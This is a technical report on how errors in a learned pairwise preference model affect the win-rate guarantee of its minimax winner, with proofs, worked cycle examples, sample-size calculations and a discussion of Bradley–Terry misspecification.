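# How errors in a learned preference model affect the true win-rate guarantee of its minimax winner

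## The preference game, its winner and the two preference relations

A minimax winner is a rule for choosing among options, usually at random with fixed probabilities, that no rival rule beats more than half the time in head-to-head comparisons. The idea comes from voting theory. Researchers later adopted it as a target for training language models, because much of the evidence about what people want from these models comes from showing a person two answers to the same question and asking which is better.

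The usual method uses these comparisons to give every answer a score, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Scores put all answers in a single order, but a population's preferences may not fit one. For example, one majority can prefer a to b, a second b to c, and a third c to a. A minimax winner exists even then, but computing it requires the probability that people prefer one answer to the other for every pair. Developers don't have all these probabilities. They have a preference model fitted to a limited number of comparisons, and they compute the winner under that model. The win rate this winner guarantees under people's actual preferences depends on where the preference model is wrong and by how much.

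### Responses, policies and two tables of preferences

A response y is one possible output for a prompt x. A policy π assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. A language model is a policy because it samples its output.

The true preference relation P* contains, for each pair of responses, the probability P*(y ≻ y' | x) that the target population prefers y to y'. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret this probability as the chance that a randomly chosen human prefers the first response. If 60 people in 100 prefer y, the probability is 0.6. It does not measure how strongly anyone prefers y, and P* depends on the mix of people in the population.

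The learned preference model P̂ is an estimate of P*. In the method of Munos and colleagues, a network takes in the prompt and both responses and outputs a probability, which supervised training fits to the choices people made. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) uses both relations in one problem. Its algorithm can query P̂ without limit but has no access to P*, and the quality of its output is measured under P*. This report asks what a winner of P̂ guarantees under P*.

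Both relations satisfy skew symmetry:

P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1.

The property P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1 implies that P(y ≻ y) = 1/2. P* has this property automatically if every person picks exactly one of the two responses. A network that takes in the responses in order may not have it, so the designer has to impose it. Hosseini and colleagues do this by querying each pair in one order only and filling in the other entry as one minus the first. The margin, P(y ≻ y') − 1/2, is often easier to work with and changes sign when the two responses are swapped.

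The expected win rate of one policy against another is the average over independent draws from each:

P(π ≻ π') = E[P(y ≻ y')], with y drawn from π and y' from π'.

The later arguments rely mainly on two properties of this average. It inherits skew symmetry, so P(π ≻ π) = 1/2 for every policy π. It is also linear in each policy, so the strongest opponent of π can always be a single response, because a mixture of responses does no better against π than the best response in the mixture.

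Prompts need little attention if a policy may choose its distribution separately for each one, because the problem then splits into one game per prompt. From here on the prompt is fixed and x drops out of the notation. (The split fails if the choices at different prompts constrain each other, as they do in a network of limited size. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, handle that case by treating whole policies as the options and randomizing over them.)

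### Why a winner exists

In this example, three responses have P(a ≻ b) = 0.6, P(b ≻ c) = 0.7 and P(c ≻ a) = 0.8. Each row below shows one response's win rates.

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| c | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Two players each choose a response; the first wants a high win rate and the second wants to keep it low. If the first player must commit first to a single response, its best choice is b, and the second player answers with a, which holds the win rate to 0.4. If the second player must commit first, its best choice is also b, and the first player answers with a and gets 0.6, which is 0.2 more than it gets by committing first.

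Randomizing removes that advantage. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that when both players may choose policies, and not only single responses, the order of commitment makes no difference:

max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π') = min over π' of max over π of P(π ≻ π').

Both sides equal the value of the game, which is 1/2 by skew symmetry. The second player can copy any policy π the first commits to and hold the win rate to 1/2, so the left side is at most 1/2. The first player can likewise copy any π' the second commits to, so the right side is at least 1/2. Since the sides are equal, both are 1/2. With finitely many responses, some policy attains the maximum on the left. This policy is a minimax winner, and its expected win rate is at least 1/2 against every opponent. The argument does not require preferences to be transitive or to come from a score.

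*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) traces the concept to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and to Peter Fishburn, who studied it in more detail in 1984. Social choice theorists call the winners maximal lotteries. Dudík and colleagues introduced the name von Neumann winner for systems that learn from pairwise feedback, such as search engines. Munos and colleagues brought the concept to language models as a Nash equilibrium. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses the term minimax winner, though its experiments are on simulated control tasks.

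### The winner of a three-response cycle

Suppose a beats b by margin p, b beats c by margin q, and c beats a by margin r, all positive. Let the policy put weights A, B and C on the three responses. It is a winner if its expected margin is at least zero against each of them:

- against a: Cr − Bp ≥ 0
- against b: Ap − Cq ≥ 0
- against c: Bq − Ar ≥ 0

The second condition gives Ap ≥ Cq. By the first, C ≥ Bp/r, so Cq ≥ Bpq/r. By the third, Bq ≥ Ar, so Bpq/r ≥ Ap. The chain starts and ends at Ap, so every inequality in it is an equality, and up to scale only one set of weights satisfies all three:

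(A, B, C) = (q, r, p) / (p + q + r).

Each response gets weight in proportion to the margin between the *other two*. In the table above p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and r = 0.3, so the winner plays a one third of the time, b half the time and c one sixth of the time, and it ties with all three. Oddly, if a's margin over b grows, a's share falls and c's rises, because c beats a. Kreweras used only the direction of each majority, not its size, so in that version the responses in every three-response cycle get equal weights.

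An example in Munos and colleagues can be used to check the formula. The population has three types of people, and each type has a firm preference between one pair of answers and no preference between the other pairs. If the first type is 30% of the population and the other two are 35% each, y₂ beats y₁ with probability 0.65, y₁ beats y₃ with probability 0.675, and y₃ beats y₂ with probability 0.675. The formula puts 0.35 on y₁, 0.35 on y₂ and 0.30 on y₃, which matches the equilibrium they state. A score fitted to the same population is slightly higher for y₁ than for the others, so a policy that maximizes the score always outputs y₁.

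The winner also depends on the mix of users in the population. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies these lotteries as an alternative to ranking AI models, gives an example with two groups of users. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3, each with probability 0.8. Among Spanish speakers, the only difference is that model 3 beats model 1, also with probability 0.8. If a quarter of the users are English speakers, the pooled margins above one half are 0.3 for model 1 over model 2, 0.3 for model 2 over model 3, and 0.15 for model 3 over model 1. The winner then plays the three models with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If more than half of the users are English speakers, the winner is model 1 alone. A guarantee under P* therefore applies to the pooled population, and a group within it may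 fare worse.

Mixing is needed only when no single response beats or ties all the others. A response that beats every other one is a Condorcet winner, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that it is then the only equilibrium. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) shows that a game drawn at random from a well-behaved distribution almost surely has a winner that puts weight on an odd number of options, which is why the smallest interesting case has three responses. With three options, the winner is a single option in three quarters of such games and a mix of all three in the rest. Political elections seem to produce cycles less often than that, and Brandl and colleagues cite strong evidence that most elections have a Condorcet winner. It is unclear how far this applies to the enormous set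 of possible responses to a prompt, and in the simulations they mention, Condorcet winners generally become rarer as the number of alternatives grows.

A game can also have several winners. Brandl and colleagues show that this happens only for a negligible set of preference profiles, while Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, write that general preference matrices typically have infinitely many equilibria. Exact ties could account for some of the disagreement. If a population treats two differently worded responses alike, a winner can split their combined probability between them in any proportion. A bound on what a winner of P̂ achieves should therefore hold for whichever winner the solver returns.

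### Shortfall, duality gap and units

The shortfall of a policy is the amount by which its worst win rate under P* falls below one half:

shortfall(π) = 1/2 − min over π' of P*(π ≻ π'),

where π' ranges over the allowed opponents. If every policy is allowed, the shortfall is never negative, because π can meet itself, and it is zero exactly when π is a minimax winner of P*. In the example with win rates 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, always answering b has a shortfall of 0.1 and always answering a has a shortfall of 0.3.

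Suppose those three numbers are the true ones, and a learned model gets the direction of each preference right but sets every margin to 0.2. Its winner plays each response one third of the time and wins half the time against any policy under P̂. Under P*, the same policy wins 56.7% of the time against a, but only 46.7% against b and against c. Its worst-case win rate is therefore one thirtieth below one half, a shortfall that can't be detected from P̂ alone.

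Many papers report the duality gap instead, the best win rate any opponent achieves against π minus the worst win rate of π:

gap(π) = max over π' of P*(π' ≻ π) − min over π' of P*(π ≻ π').

Let m be the worst win rate of π. Skew symmetry gives P*(π' ≻ π) = 1 − P*(π ≻ π'), so the first term of the gap is 1 − m and the second is m. The gap is therefore (1 − m) − m = 2(1/2 − m), twice the shortfall. For the uniform policy above, the gap is 53.3% minus 46.7%, or one fifteenth. The same proof works for a restricted set of opponents, provided both terms use the same set.

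Papers also differ in scale. Many replace the probability P by ℓ = 2P − 1, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. This doubles every difference between win rates, so a duality gap on that scale is four times the shortfall. For example, a gap of 0.2 means a worst win rate of 45%. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses this convention. Chen and colleagues subtract 1/2 without doubling, which leaves the gap unchanged. Definitions of an "ε-approximate winner" also vary. Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, require a duality gap of at most ε between win rates, while Dudík and colleagues require a worst outcome of at least −ε on the doubled scale. Both definitions imply a shortfall of at most ε/2.

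| Work | Quantity it reports | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | gap between win rates | half the figure |
| Chen and colleagues | gap between margins | half the figure |
| Wang and colleagues | gap between win rates | half the figure |
| Dudík and colleagues | worst outcome, from −1 to +1 | half the figure |
| *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* | gap in ℓ, from −1 to +1 | a quarter of the figure |

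### The coverage coefficient

The responses that annotators compare come from some policy, the data policy, written μ here. It is often the starting model that later training stays near, in which case it is also the reference policy. P̂ tends to be more reliable on responses that μ produces often, so it matters how far a new policy moves away from μ. The coverage coefficient measures this:

C(π) = E[π(y)/μ(y)], with y drawn from π, or equivalently the sum over responses of π(y)²/μ(y).

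It equals 1 when the two policies agree and is larger otherwise. Hosseini and colleagues note that it is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the distance between distributions. (*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* has 1 plus twice the divergence, because its divergence carries a factor of one half; the coefficient is the same.)

Suppose μ produces a half the time and b and c a quarter of the time each. The winner computed earlier, with weights 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, has

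C = (1/9)/(1/2) + (1/4)/(1/4) + (1/36)/(1/4) = 2/9 + 1 + 1/9 = 4/3.

A policy that always gives the same response y has a coefficient of 1/μ(y). This is 4 for b in this example, and 1,000 for a response that μ produces once in a thousand samples. The worst opponent can always be a policy that gives a single response, so an opponent's coefficient may be very large even where the winner's is close to 1. Guarantees from a fixed set of comparisons therefore also need a condition on the opponents, such as unilateral coverage, which requires the data to cover the true winner paired with every possible opponent.

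## When every pair is predicted to within a fixed error

The simplest assumption about a preference model is that its errors have a known maximum. Let ε be a number such that

|P̂(y ≻ y') − P*(y ≻ y')| ≤ ε for every pair of responses.

With ε = 0.05, if 60% of people prefer y to y', the model's prediction lies between 55% and 65%. This assumption is demanding because it covers pairs that no annotator has compared, and justifying it can take a very large number of comparisons. If it holds, a minimax winner of P̂ wins at least 1/2 − ε of the time against every opponent under P*.

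### The bound and its proof

Let π̂ be a minimax winner of P̂ and let π' be any opponent.

1. Both win rates are averages over the same pairs, so P̂(π̂ ≻ π') − P*(π̂ ≻ π') is the average of P̂(y ≻ y') − P*(y ≻ y'), with y drawn from π̂ and y' from π'.
2. No term in this average exceeds ε, so the average doesn't either. Therefore P*(π̂ ≻ π') ≥ P̂(π̂ ≻ π') − ε.
3. Skew symmetry makes the value of the learned game 1/2, and π̂ is a winner of that game. Therefore P̂(π̂ ≻ π') ≥ 1/2.
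4. Lines 2 and 3 together give P*(π̂ ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 − ε.

Since the opponent π' was arbitrary, the shortfall of π̂ is at most ε. The duality gap is twice the shortfall, so it is at most 2ε. The proof does not depend on the number of responses or on whether the preferences contain cycles. If P̂ has several minimax winners, the bound holds for whichever one the solver returns.

Solvers usually return only an approximate winner. If its shortfall under P̂ is δ, line 3 gives 1/2 − δ instead of 1/2, so the shortfall under P* is at most ε + δ and the gap is at most 2ε + 2δ. Hosseini and colleagues likewise add twice the solver's error to their bound on the gap.

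Unlike ε, δ can be measured by a developer, who searches for the response that does best against the policy under P̂. Reducing δ also takes fairly little computation. Chen and colleagues compare algorithms by the number of steps they need to reach a given duality gap. That number grows with the inverse square of the gap for some algorithms and with the inverse for others. For the algorithm they study, it grows only with the logarithm of the inverse, provided some minimax winner gives every response positive probability. Past a certain point, extra steps improve the guarantee very little. If ε is 0.05, cutting δ from 0.005 to 0.0005 raises the guaranteed win rate from 44.5% to 44.95%.

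### Why a single ε is enough

If each estimated score is within ε of the true score, a developer who picks the response with the highest estimate can end up with one that is up to 2ε worse than the best. The chosen response's estimate may be ε too high, while the best response's estimate is ε too low. For example, with ε = 0.1, true scores of 0.60 and 0.41 could be estimated as 0.50 and 0.51, and the developer would pick a response that is 0.19 worse.

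The same thing happens in a general zero-sum game. Let V* be the value of the true game and V̂ the value of the estimated one. The best policy for the estimated game guarantees V̂ − ε in the true game, but V̂ may itself be ε below V*, so the guarantee is only V* − 2ε. (Choosing by score is the special case where the opponent has one option.)

In a preference game, V̂ and V* are both 1/2 however wrong the model is, so the second ε disappears. The table has one free number for each pair, so if the model overrates b against a, it underrates a against b by the same amount. This is a single error, whereas two scores can be wrong independently.

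Published bounds often include the factor of two. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) proves that an equilibrium of an estimated game is within 2ε of an equilibrium of the true one, for any number of players and without assuming symmetry. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) also allows the equilibrium to be approximate, which adds the solver's error to the 2ε. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) adapts the first paper's proof to antisymmetric tables, where swapping the players flips the sign of the payoff, and lowers the bound to ε. Its table holds log-odds, so the result applies to expected log-odds rather than win rates, but the proof uses only antisymmetry, which margins also have. The paper's bound for games between AI agents and tasks, where an agent and a task can't swap places,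 includes the factor of two again.

The difference between the two bounds can be large when data are scarce. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* examines three versions of the Go program AlphaGo, using 63, 65 and 133 games for the three pairings. With probability at least 0.78, every estimated win rate is within 0.15 of the true one. The general bound puts the strongest version within 0.30 of equilibrium, which guarantees it a win rate of only 20% against either of the others. Because win rates at Go are skew-symmetric, the bound of one ε applies, and it raises the guarantee to 35% from the same data.

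The bound of Dudík and colleagues has the factor of two for a different reason. The true table in their problem is skew-symmetric, but their estimate isn't, because each observed comparison fills in one entry and leaves the mirror entry at zero. The value of the estimated game can therefore differ from that of the true game. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, extend the result to several criteria, such as the comfort and speed of a self-driving car. There may be no policy that wins half the time on every criterion, so the best achievable outcome depends on the table, and their proof adds an error at the learned winner to an error at the true winner. With one criterion and a skew-symmetric estimate, the proof above gives a bound half as large as theirs.

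Losing skew symmetry does real damage. In this example ε is 0.05, and 59% of people prefer a to b.

| Win rate | True | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| a against a | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| a against b | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| b against a | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| b against b | 0.50 | 0.55 |

In the learned table b does better than a against both opponents, so the best policy for that table always plays b. Its true shortfall is 0.09, almost 2ε. The repair is to average each entry with one minus its mirror entry:

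(P̂(y ≻ y') + 1 − P̂(y' ≻ y)) / 2.

The result is skew-symmetric. Its error on any pair is the average of two errors that are each at most ε, so the repair never increases the maximum error. In this example, the repaired win rate of a over b is 0.54, and the winner is a.

### A near tie attains the bound

An example with two responses, a and b, shows that the bound of ε can't be lowered. Let ε be 0.05, and suppose the model gives b a win rate of 0.501 against a when the true rate is 0.451. The winner of P̂ always plays b. It loses to a 54.9% of the time, so its shortfall is 0.049. Moving the learned win rate closer to 0.5 while keeping the error at 0.05 brings the shortfall arbitrarily close to ε. At an exact tie, every policy is a winner of P̂, including the one that always plays b, whose shortfall is exactly ε.

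This applies to winners of P̂, and other policies may do better. In this example, playing a and b half the time each would have a shortfall of about 0.025, and the same would be true if the error of 0.05 were in the opposite direction. P̂ alone gives no reason to mix, since it ranks b ahead. Mixing makes sense if we also know that the model could be wrong by more than the 0.001 that separates the two.

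### Only overestimates of the winner count

The proof treats every error as if it were as large as possible and hurt the winner. An exact equation for one opponent shows how much this throws away. For any response y,

P*(π̂ ≻ y) = P̂(π̂ ≻ y) − E[P̂(y' ≻ y) − P*(y' ≻ y)], with y' drawn from π̂.

The last term is the model's average overestimate of π̂ against y. Since P̂(π̂ ≻ y) is at least 1/2,

shortfall(π̂) ≤ max over y of E[P̂(y' ≻ y) − P*(y' ≻ y)], with y' drawn from π̂.

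As before, it is enough to check π̂ against single responses. If the model underestimates π̂'s win rate against one of them, the true rate is higher, so the error doesn't weaken the guarantee. Errors on pairs where π̂ plays neither response don't affect the gap between its learned and true win rates. Overestimates against different opponents don't add up, because the shortfall depends only on the worst opponent.

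The bound is further tightened against responses that π̂ itself plays. If π̂ plays y with probability w, then a fraction w of the comparisons against y are between y and itself, where the model makes no error, so the model overestimates π̂'s win rate against y by at most (1 − w)ε. If π̂ plays three responses equally often, the overestimate against each of them is at most 2ε/3.

For responses outside the mixture, the error can be as large as ε, but P̂(π̂ ≻ y) is often above 1/2, which guarantees a true win rate above 1/2 − ε. The strongest of the three AlphaGo versions won 61% of its recorded games against one rival. If the error is at most 0.15, its true win rate against that rival is at least 46%, compared with 35% from the general bound.

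A cycle illustrates the discount. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by a true margin of 0.2, so the true minimax winner plays each response one third of the time. Suppose also that the model predicts margins of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for these pairs, in that order. π̂ weights each response in proportion to the predicted margin between the other two, so it plays a, b and c with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

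| Opponent | Win rate of π̂ under P̂ | Average overestimate | Win rate of π̂ under P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | −6.7 points | 56.7% |
| b | 50% | 3.3 points | 46.7% |
| c | 50% | 3.3 points | 46.7% |

The largest error is 0.1, so the simple bound allows a shortfall of 0.1, but the actual shortfall is 0.033. The model's only errors are that it overrates a by 0.1 against both b and c. Since π̂ plays a only a third of the time, the model overestimates π̂'s win rate against b and against c by a third of 0.1. The same errors make it underestimate π̂'s win rate against a.

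The model can't overestimate π̂'s win rate against every response that π̂ plays. If y is also drawn from π̂, the average overestimate is zero, because the error on each pair appears once with each sign. This is why the two opponents that do better than the model predicts are offset by one that does worse.

Errors of the same size can do more harm in another cycle, where π̂ plays the overrated response more often. Suppose the model has a beating b by 0.05, b beating c by 0.4 and c beating a by 0.05. Then π̂ plays a 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. If the model again overrates a by 0.1 against both b and c, then a actually loses to b by 0.05 and to c by 0.15, and the shortfall is 0.08.

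Random errors may also partly cancel within the mixture. Bhatia and colleagues study a winner computed from observed win frequencies, assuming that the true winner is unique and gives every response positive probability. With enough comparisons, their bound on the shortfall is proportional to the square root of a variance term. For each opponent, this term is the sum, over all responses, of the response's squared weight in the true winner times P*(1 − P*) for that response against the opponent. The largest of these sums determines the bound. If the winner spreads its weight equally over d responses, the sum is at most 1/(4d), compared with 1/4 if the same formula were applied with all the weight on one response.

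Winners may mix only a few responses, which would limit this benefit. Dudík and colleagues sampled over a million preference matrices from a set of search-ranking methods, with simulated users. No winner mixed more than five options, and the vast majority used one or three. The cancellation also depends on the errors being independent. A neural network probably makes similar errors on similar responses, and averaging does not cancel those errors.

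### The winner can change when its guarantee barely does

The bound limits how badly π̂ can do under P*, but π̂ can still differ completely from the true winner. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer a to b and the model predicts 49.9%. The true winner always plays a and the learned one always plays b, even though the error is only 0.002 and the shortfall is 0.001.

Balduzzi and colleagues give an example of the same jump with three options, again in log-odds. They start from a cycle with equal margins and gradually add an ordinary ranking in which a is best. Weight moves from b to a and c until a and c have almost half each. When the ranking is strong enough that a no longer loses to c, the weight on a jumps from one half to one.

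Suppose a beats b by a margin of 0.3, b beats c by 0.3, and c beats a by 0.001. The true winner plays a and c 49.9% of the time each, and b the rest of the time. If the model instead predicts that a beats c by 0.001, its winner always plays a. This moves about half of the probability from c to a, but the worst win rate under P* is 49.9%.

Balduzzi and colleagues call this kind of continuity "quite weak" because it applies to the payoff but not to the equilibrium. In the reverse direction, Bhatia and colleagues prove that policies with similar probabilities have similar worst-case win rates.

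How far the learned winner moves depends on the size of the errors relative to the margins, while the shortfall depends on the errors' absolute size. If the margins in the earlier cycle were ten times smaller, at 0.02 each, and the model predicted 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the learned winner would again play 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, because the weights depend only on the ratios between the margins. But the shortfall would fall from 0.033 to 0.0033.

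Whether the jump matters depends on what the developer wants. Two preference models that differ by less than a percentage point can lead to systems that answer the same prompt differently but have nearly the same guaranteed win rate. P* doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so we can't tell from the shortfall whether an even split means people are indifferent or strongly divided. Regularization can make the policy more stable, but it weakens the guarantee.

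### When the learned winner is the true winner

Recovery is exact if one response is far enough ahead. Suppose a response w truly beats every other response by a margin of at least m, with m greater than ε. For every other y,

P̂(w ≻ y) ≥ P*(w ≻ y) − ε ≥ 1/2 + m − ε > 1/2.

So w also beats every other response under P̂. This makes w a Condorcet winner and therefore the only winner of P̂, and its true shortfall is zero. The model can be completely wrong about how the other responses rank against each other, because the argument uses only comparisons that involve w.

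The margin must be greater than ε. If w leads some response by exactly ε, the model may predict a tie, and the solver may then return the other response. If the lead is smaller than ε, the model may reverse it, as in the near tie above.

A developer doesn't know the true margins, but can check the learned ones. If a response beats every other by more than ε under P̂, it also beats every other under P*, so it is the true winner. A response whose true margins are all above 2ε will always pass this check. One whose smallest true margin is between ε and 2ε will still be the winner under P̂, but may not pass the check.

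An approximate solver gets close to w but may not reach it. Under P̂, moving probability p from w to other responses lowers a policy's win rate against w by at least p(m − ε). A policy with a shortfall of δ under P̂ therefore puts at most δ/(m − ε) of its probability on other responses, which is 10% when m = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.005.

The condition on w is usually too strict for language models, because the best response to a prompt normally has close paraphrases that it can't beat by much. A similar condition can instead be applied to a group of responses. If every member of a set S truly beats every response outside S by more than ε, then every member of S also beats every response outside S under P̂, and π̂ plays only members of S.

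To see why, suppose π̂ played members of S with total probability λ < 1. If λ = 0, π̂ loses to any member of S. If λ > 0, let σ be the policy that π̂ follows when it plays a member of S. Against σ, π̂ ties on average when it plays within S, by skew symmetry, and wins less than half the time when it plays outside S, so its overall win rate is below 1/2. Both cases are impossible for a minimax winner of P̂.

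Suppose ten wordings of one answer tie with each other exactly, and each beats every other response at least 60% of the time. A model with ε = 0.05 may predict spurious preferences among the ten, and these determine which wordings π̂ uses and how often. The true shortfall is still zero, because π̂ ties with every wording and wins at least 60% of the time against everything else.

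## How comparison data yield an error figure

The guarantee of 1/2 − ε takes ε as given, but annotators supply only labels recording which of two responses a person preferred. A developer can estimate the win rate of each pair separately, which bounds the error on every pair but requires a very large number of labels. Fitting a model that generalizes from some pairs to others requires far fewer labels but bounds only an average error. Both methods assume that the labels come from the target population, and the second also assumes that the model can represent P*.

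### Counting every pair

Suppose m randomly chosen people compare the same two responses. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. Here it implies that the observed win rate is off by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2mε²). For a single pair, 738 comparisons are therefore enough to estimate the win rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

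With 100 responses there are 4,950 pairs, and ε has to hold for all of them at once. The probability that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the individual probabilities (the union bound), so it is enough that

4,950 × 2exp(−2m × 0.05²) ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ ln(198,000)/0.005 ≈ 2,440.

The calculation gives 2,440 comparisons per pair, or about 12 million in total. This is not far above the figure of about 1,950 per pair that a normal approximation gives for win rates near one half.

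The number of pairs accounts for most of the comparisons needed. Covering all 4,950 pairs at once takes only 3.3 times as many comparisons per pair as covering one, because the count per pair grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs. But 1,000 responses form almost half a million pairs and need about 1.7 billion comparisons. Halving ε also quadruples the count. With 4,950 pairs, a developer who wanted a shortfall of at most 0.05 and relied on the general bound of 2ε would need ε = 0.025 and 48 million comparisons, four times as many as the bound for skew-symmetric tables requires.

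Bhatia and colleagues analyze the case where each annotator sees a randomly chosen pair, so some pairs get fewer comparisons than others. They apply Hoeffding's inequality twice, first to show that, with enough data, every pair gets at least half its expected share of comparisons, and then to bound the errors in the win rates. For d responses, the winner of the estimated table has a shortfall of at most ε after d²/ε² comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant. With k criteria, reaching the same bound takes k times as many comparisons.

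They also prove that no method can do much better, but only for two or more criteria and a number of comparisons of at least order d⁴k. The proof constructs two sets of preferences that are hard to tell apart from data but differ in the best outcome any policy can achieve. This construction fails for the ordinary minimax winner, which has only one criterion, because the best achievable outcome is then always a win rate of one half. Their variance-based bound suggests that an ordinary winner may well need fewer comparisons. If the true winner is unique and plays all d responses equally often, the number needed eventually grows in proportion to d, not d².

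### What fitting a model bounds

Nobody can fill in such a table for a language model, which has far more than 100 possible responses to each of a vast number of prompts. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a preference model on about 700,000 comparisons spread over many prompts. That is a small fraction of what the table above needs for one prompt. Training on so few comparisons can work only if labels on some pairs are informative about others, and the choice of model class makes them informative.

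Suppose the class contains N candidate preference relations, one of which is P*. Maximum likelihood picks the candidate that gives the observed labels the highest probability. Its error on the n compared pairs has a short bound:

1. For a candidate P, let S be the sum of (P − P*)² over the n pairs. The probability that P fits the labels at least as well as P* does is at most exp(−S/2).
2. By the union bound over N candidates, with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate with S above 2ln(N/δ) fits as well as P*.
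3. The chosen candidate fits at least as well as P*, because P* was available. Its mean squared error over the n pairs is therefore at most 2ln(N/δ)/n.

Ye and colleagues prove a bound of this form. They also extend it from the compared pairs to new pairs from the same source, which loosens it by another constant factor. Least squares, which picks the candidate closest to the labels coded as 0 and 1, has the same rate of about log(N)/n.

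With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, about 13,450 comparisons bring the root mean squared error on the compared pairs down to 0.05. The number of responses doesn't appear in the formula. For an infinite class, N becomes the number of candidates needed to approximate every member closely. For a neural network with billions of weights, the resulting bound is too loose to be informative at any realistic number of comparisons, so the formula explains why the error should fall with more data but doesn't give a usable ε.

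Even where it does, this ε is weaker than the one in the previous section, because it averages over pairs, weighted by how often the data source produces them. Hosseini and colleagues define their error figure the same way, as the root mean squared error on two responses drawn independently from the base policy. The difference matters even for the table of 100 responses, where 100 comparisons per pair typically bring the root mean squared error to 0.05 or less, but keeping the error on every pair within 0.05 took 2,440 comparisons per pair.

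The average error can also be small when the error on a rare response is large. Suppose the data policy produces some response once in a thousand samples, and the model is off by 0.5 on every comparison that involves it but exact on all others. The model's root mean squared error is then only 0.022. How much the average error affects the winner's guarantee depends on how far the winner and its opponents move from the data policy.

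### When the model class excludes the true preferences

Step 3 fails if P* is not in the class. The most common class, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response y a single score r(y) and predicts

P(y ≻ y') = 1/(1 + exp(r(y') − r(y))).

The log-odds of a win are then the difference between the two responses' scores, so they sum to zero around every cycle of responses. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that the converse also holds, so if every such sum is zero, some set of scores fits the log-odds exactly.

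Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 90% of the time. The log-odds sum to 6.6. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda count. Here all three averages are the same, so the scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Every policy is therefore a minimax winner of this model. The policy that gives each response a third of the time has no shortfall, but the policy that always gives a loses to c 90% of the time, so its shortfall is 0.4, which equals the model's error.

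More data won't help. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the best member of too simple a class can remain wrong even with unlimited, noiseless data. The paper measures the problem by that member's largest error, which is 0.4 in this cycle. Equal scores attain this error, and no scores do better, because at least one response must score no higher than the response it beats.

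The fit also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that Bradley–Terry training finds the score-based relation closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Each pair is weighted by how often annotators compare it. If they compare a with b, and b with c, twice as often as c with a, the fitted model has a beating b 60% of the time, b beating c 60% and a beating c 70%. Now a is the only winner, again with a shortfall of 0.4. Other sampling frequencies would have favored b or c.

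This can happen without a cycle. Suppose a beats b 90% of the time, b beats each of c, d and e 90% of the time, a beats each of those three 51% of the time, and c, d and e tie with each other. Then a is the true winner because it beats every other answer. But b has the highest average win rate, so the model scores b highest if all pairs are compared equally often. The model's winner always answers b and loses to a 90% of the time.

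These examples are extreme, and it is unclear how often preferences between language model responses look like this. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, cite evidence of intransitive comparisons in animal dominance, competitive games and human judgments. A pairwise model, which takes both responses as input, can represent a cycle. Ye and colleagues trained a pairwise model and a single-score model from the same starting network on the same data. On reasoning questions, the pairwise model was 80.7% accurate and the single-score model 74.2%. With a larger starting network, the figures were 94.8% and 87.8%. The two models had similar accuracy on the other categories. This is some evidence that a single score is too restrictive, though it doesn't show that cycles are the reason.

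### Why accuracy is not an error bound

Developers usually report a preference model's accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it favors the response the annotator chose. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each prediction falls, but a minimax winner that mixes responses also depends on how far the predictions are from 50%.

| Pair | True win rate | Learned win rate |
|---|---|---|
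| a against b | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| b against c | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| c against a | 0.51 | 0.90 |

This model predicts the majority preference correctly for every pair. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, its accuracy on their labels is 77%, the highest any model could reach. Its minimax winner plays each response a third of the time. That policy wins 37% of the time against a, which is 0.13 below the 50% that the true minimax winner guarantees. The true winner plays a and c about 49% of the time each and b about 1%.

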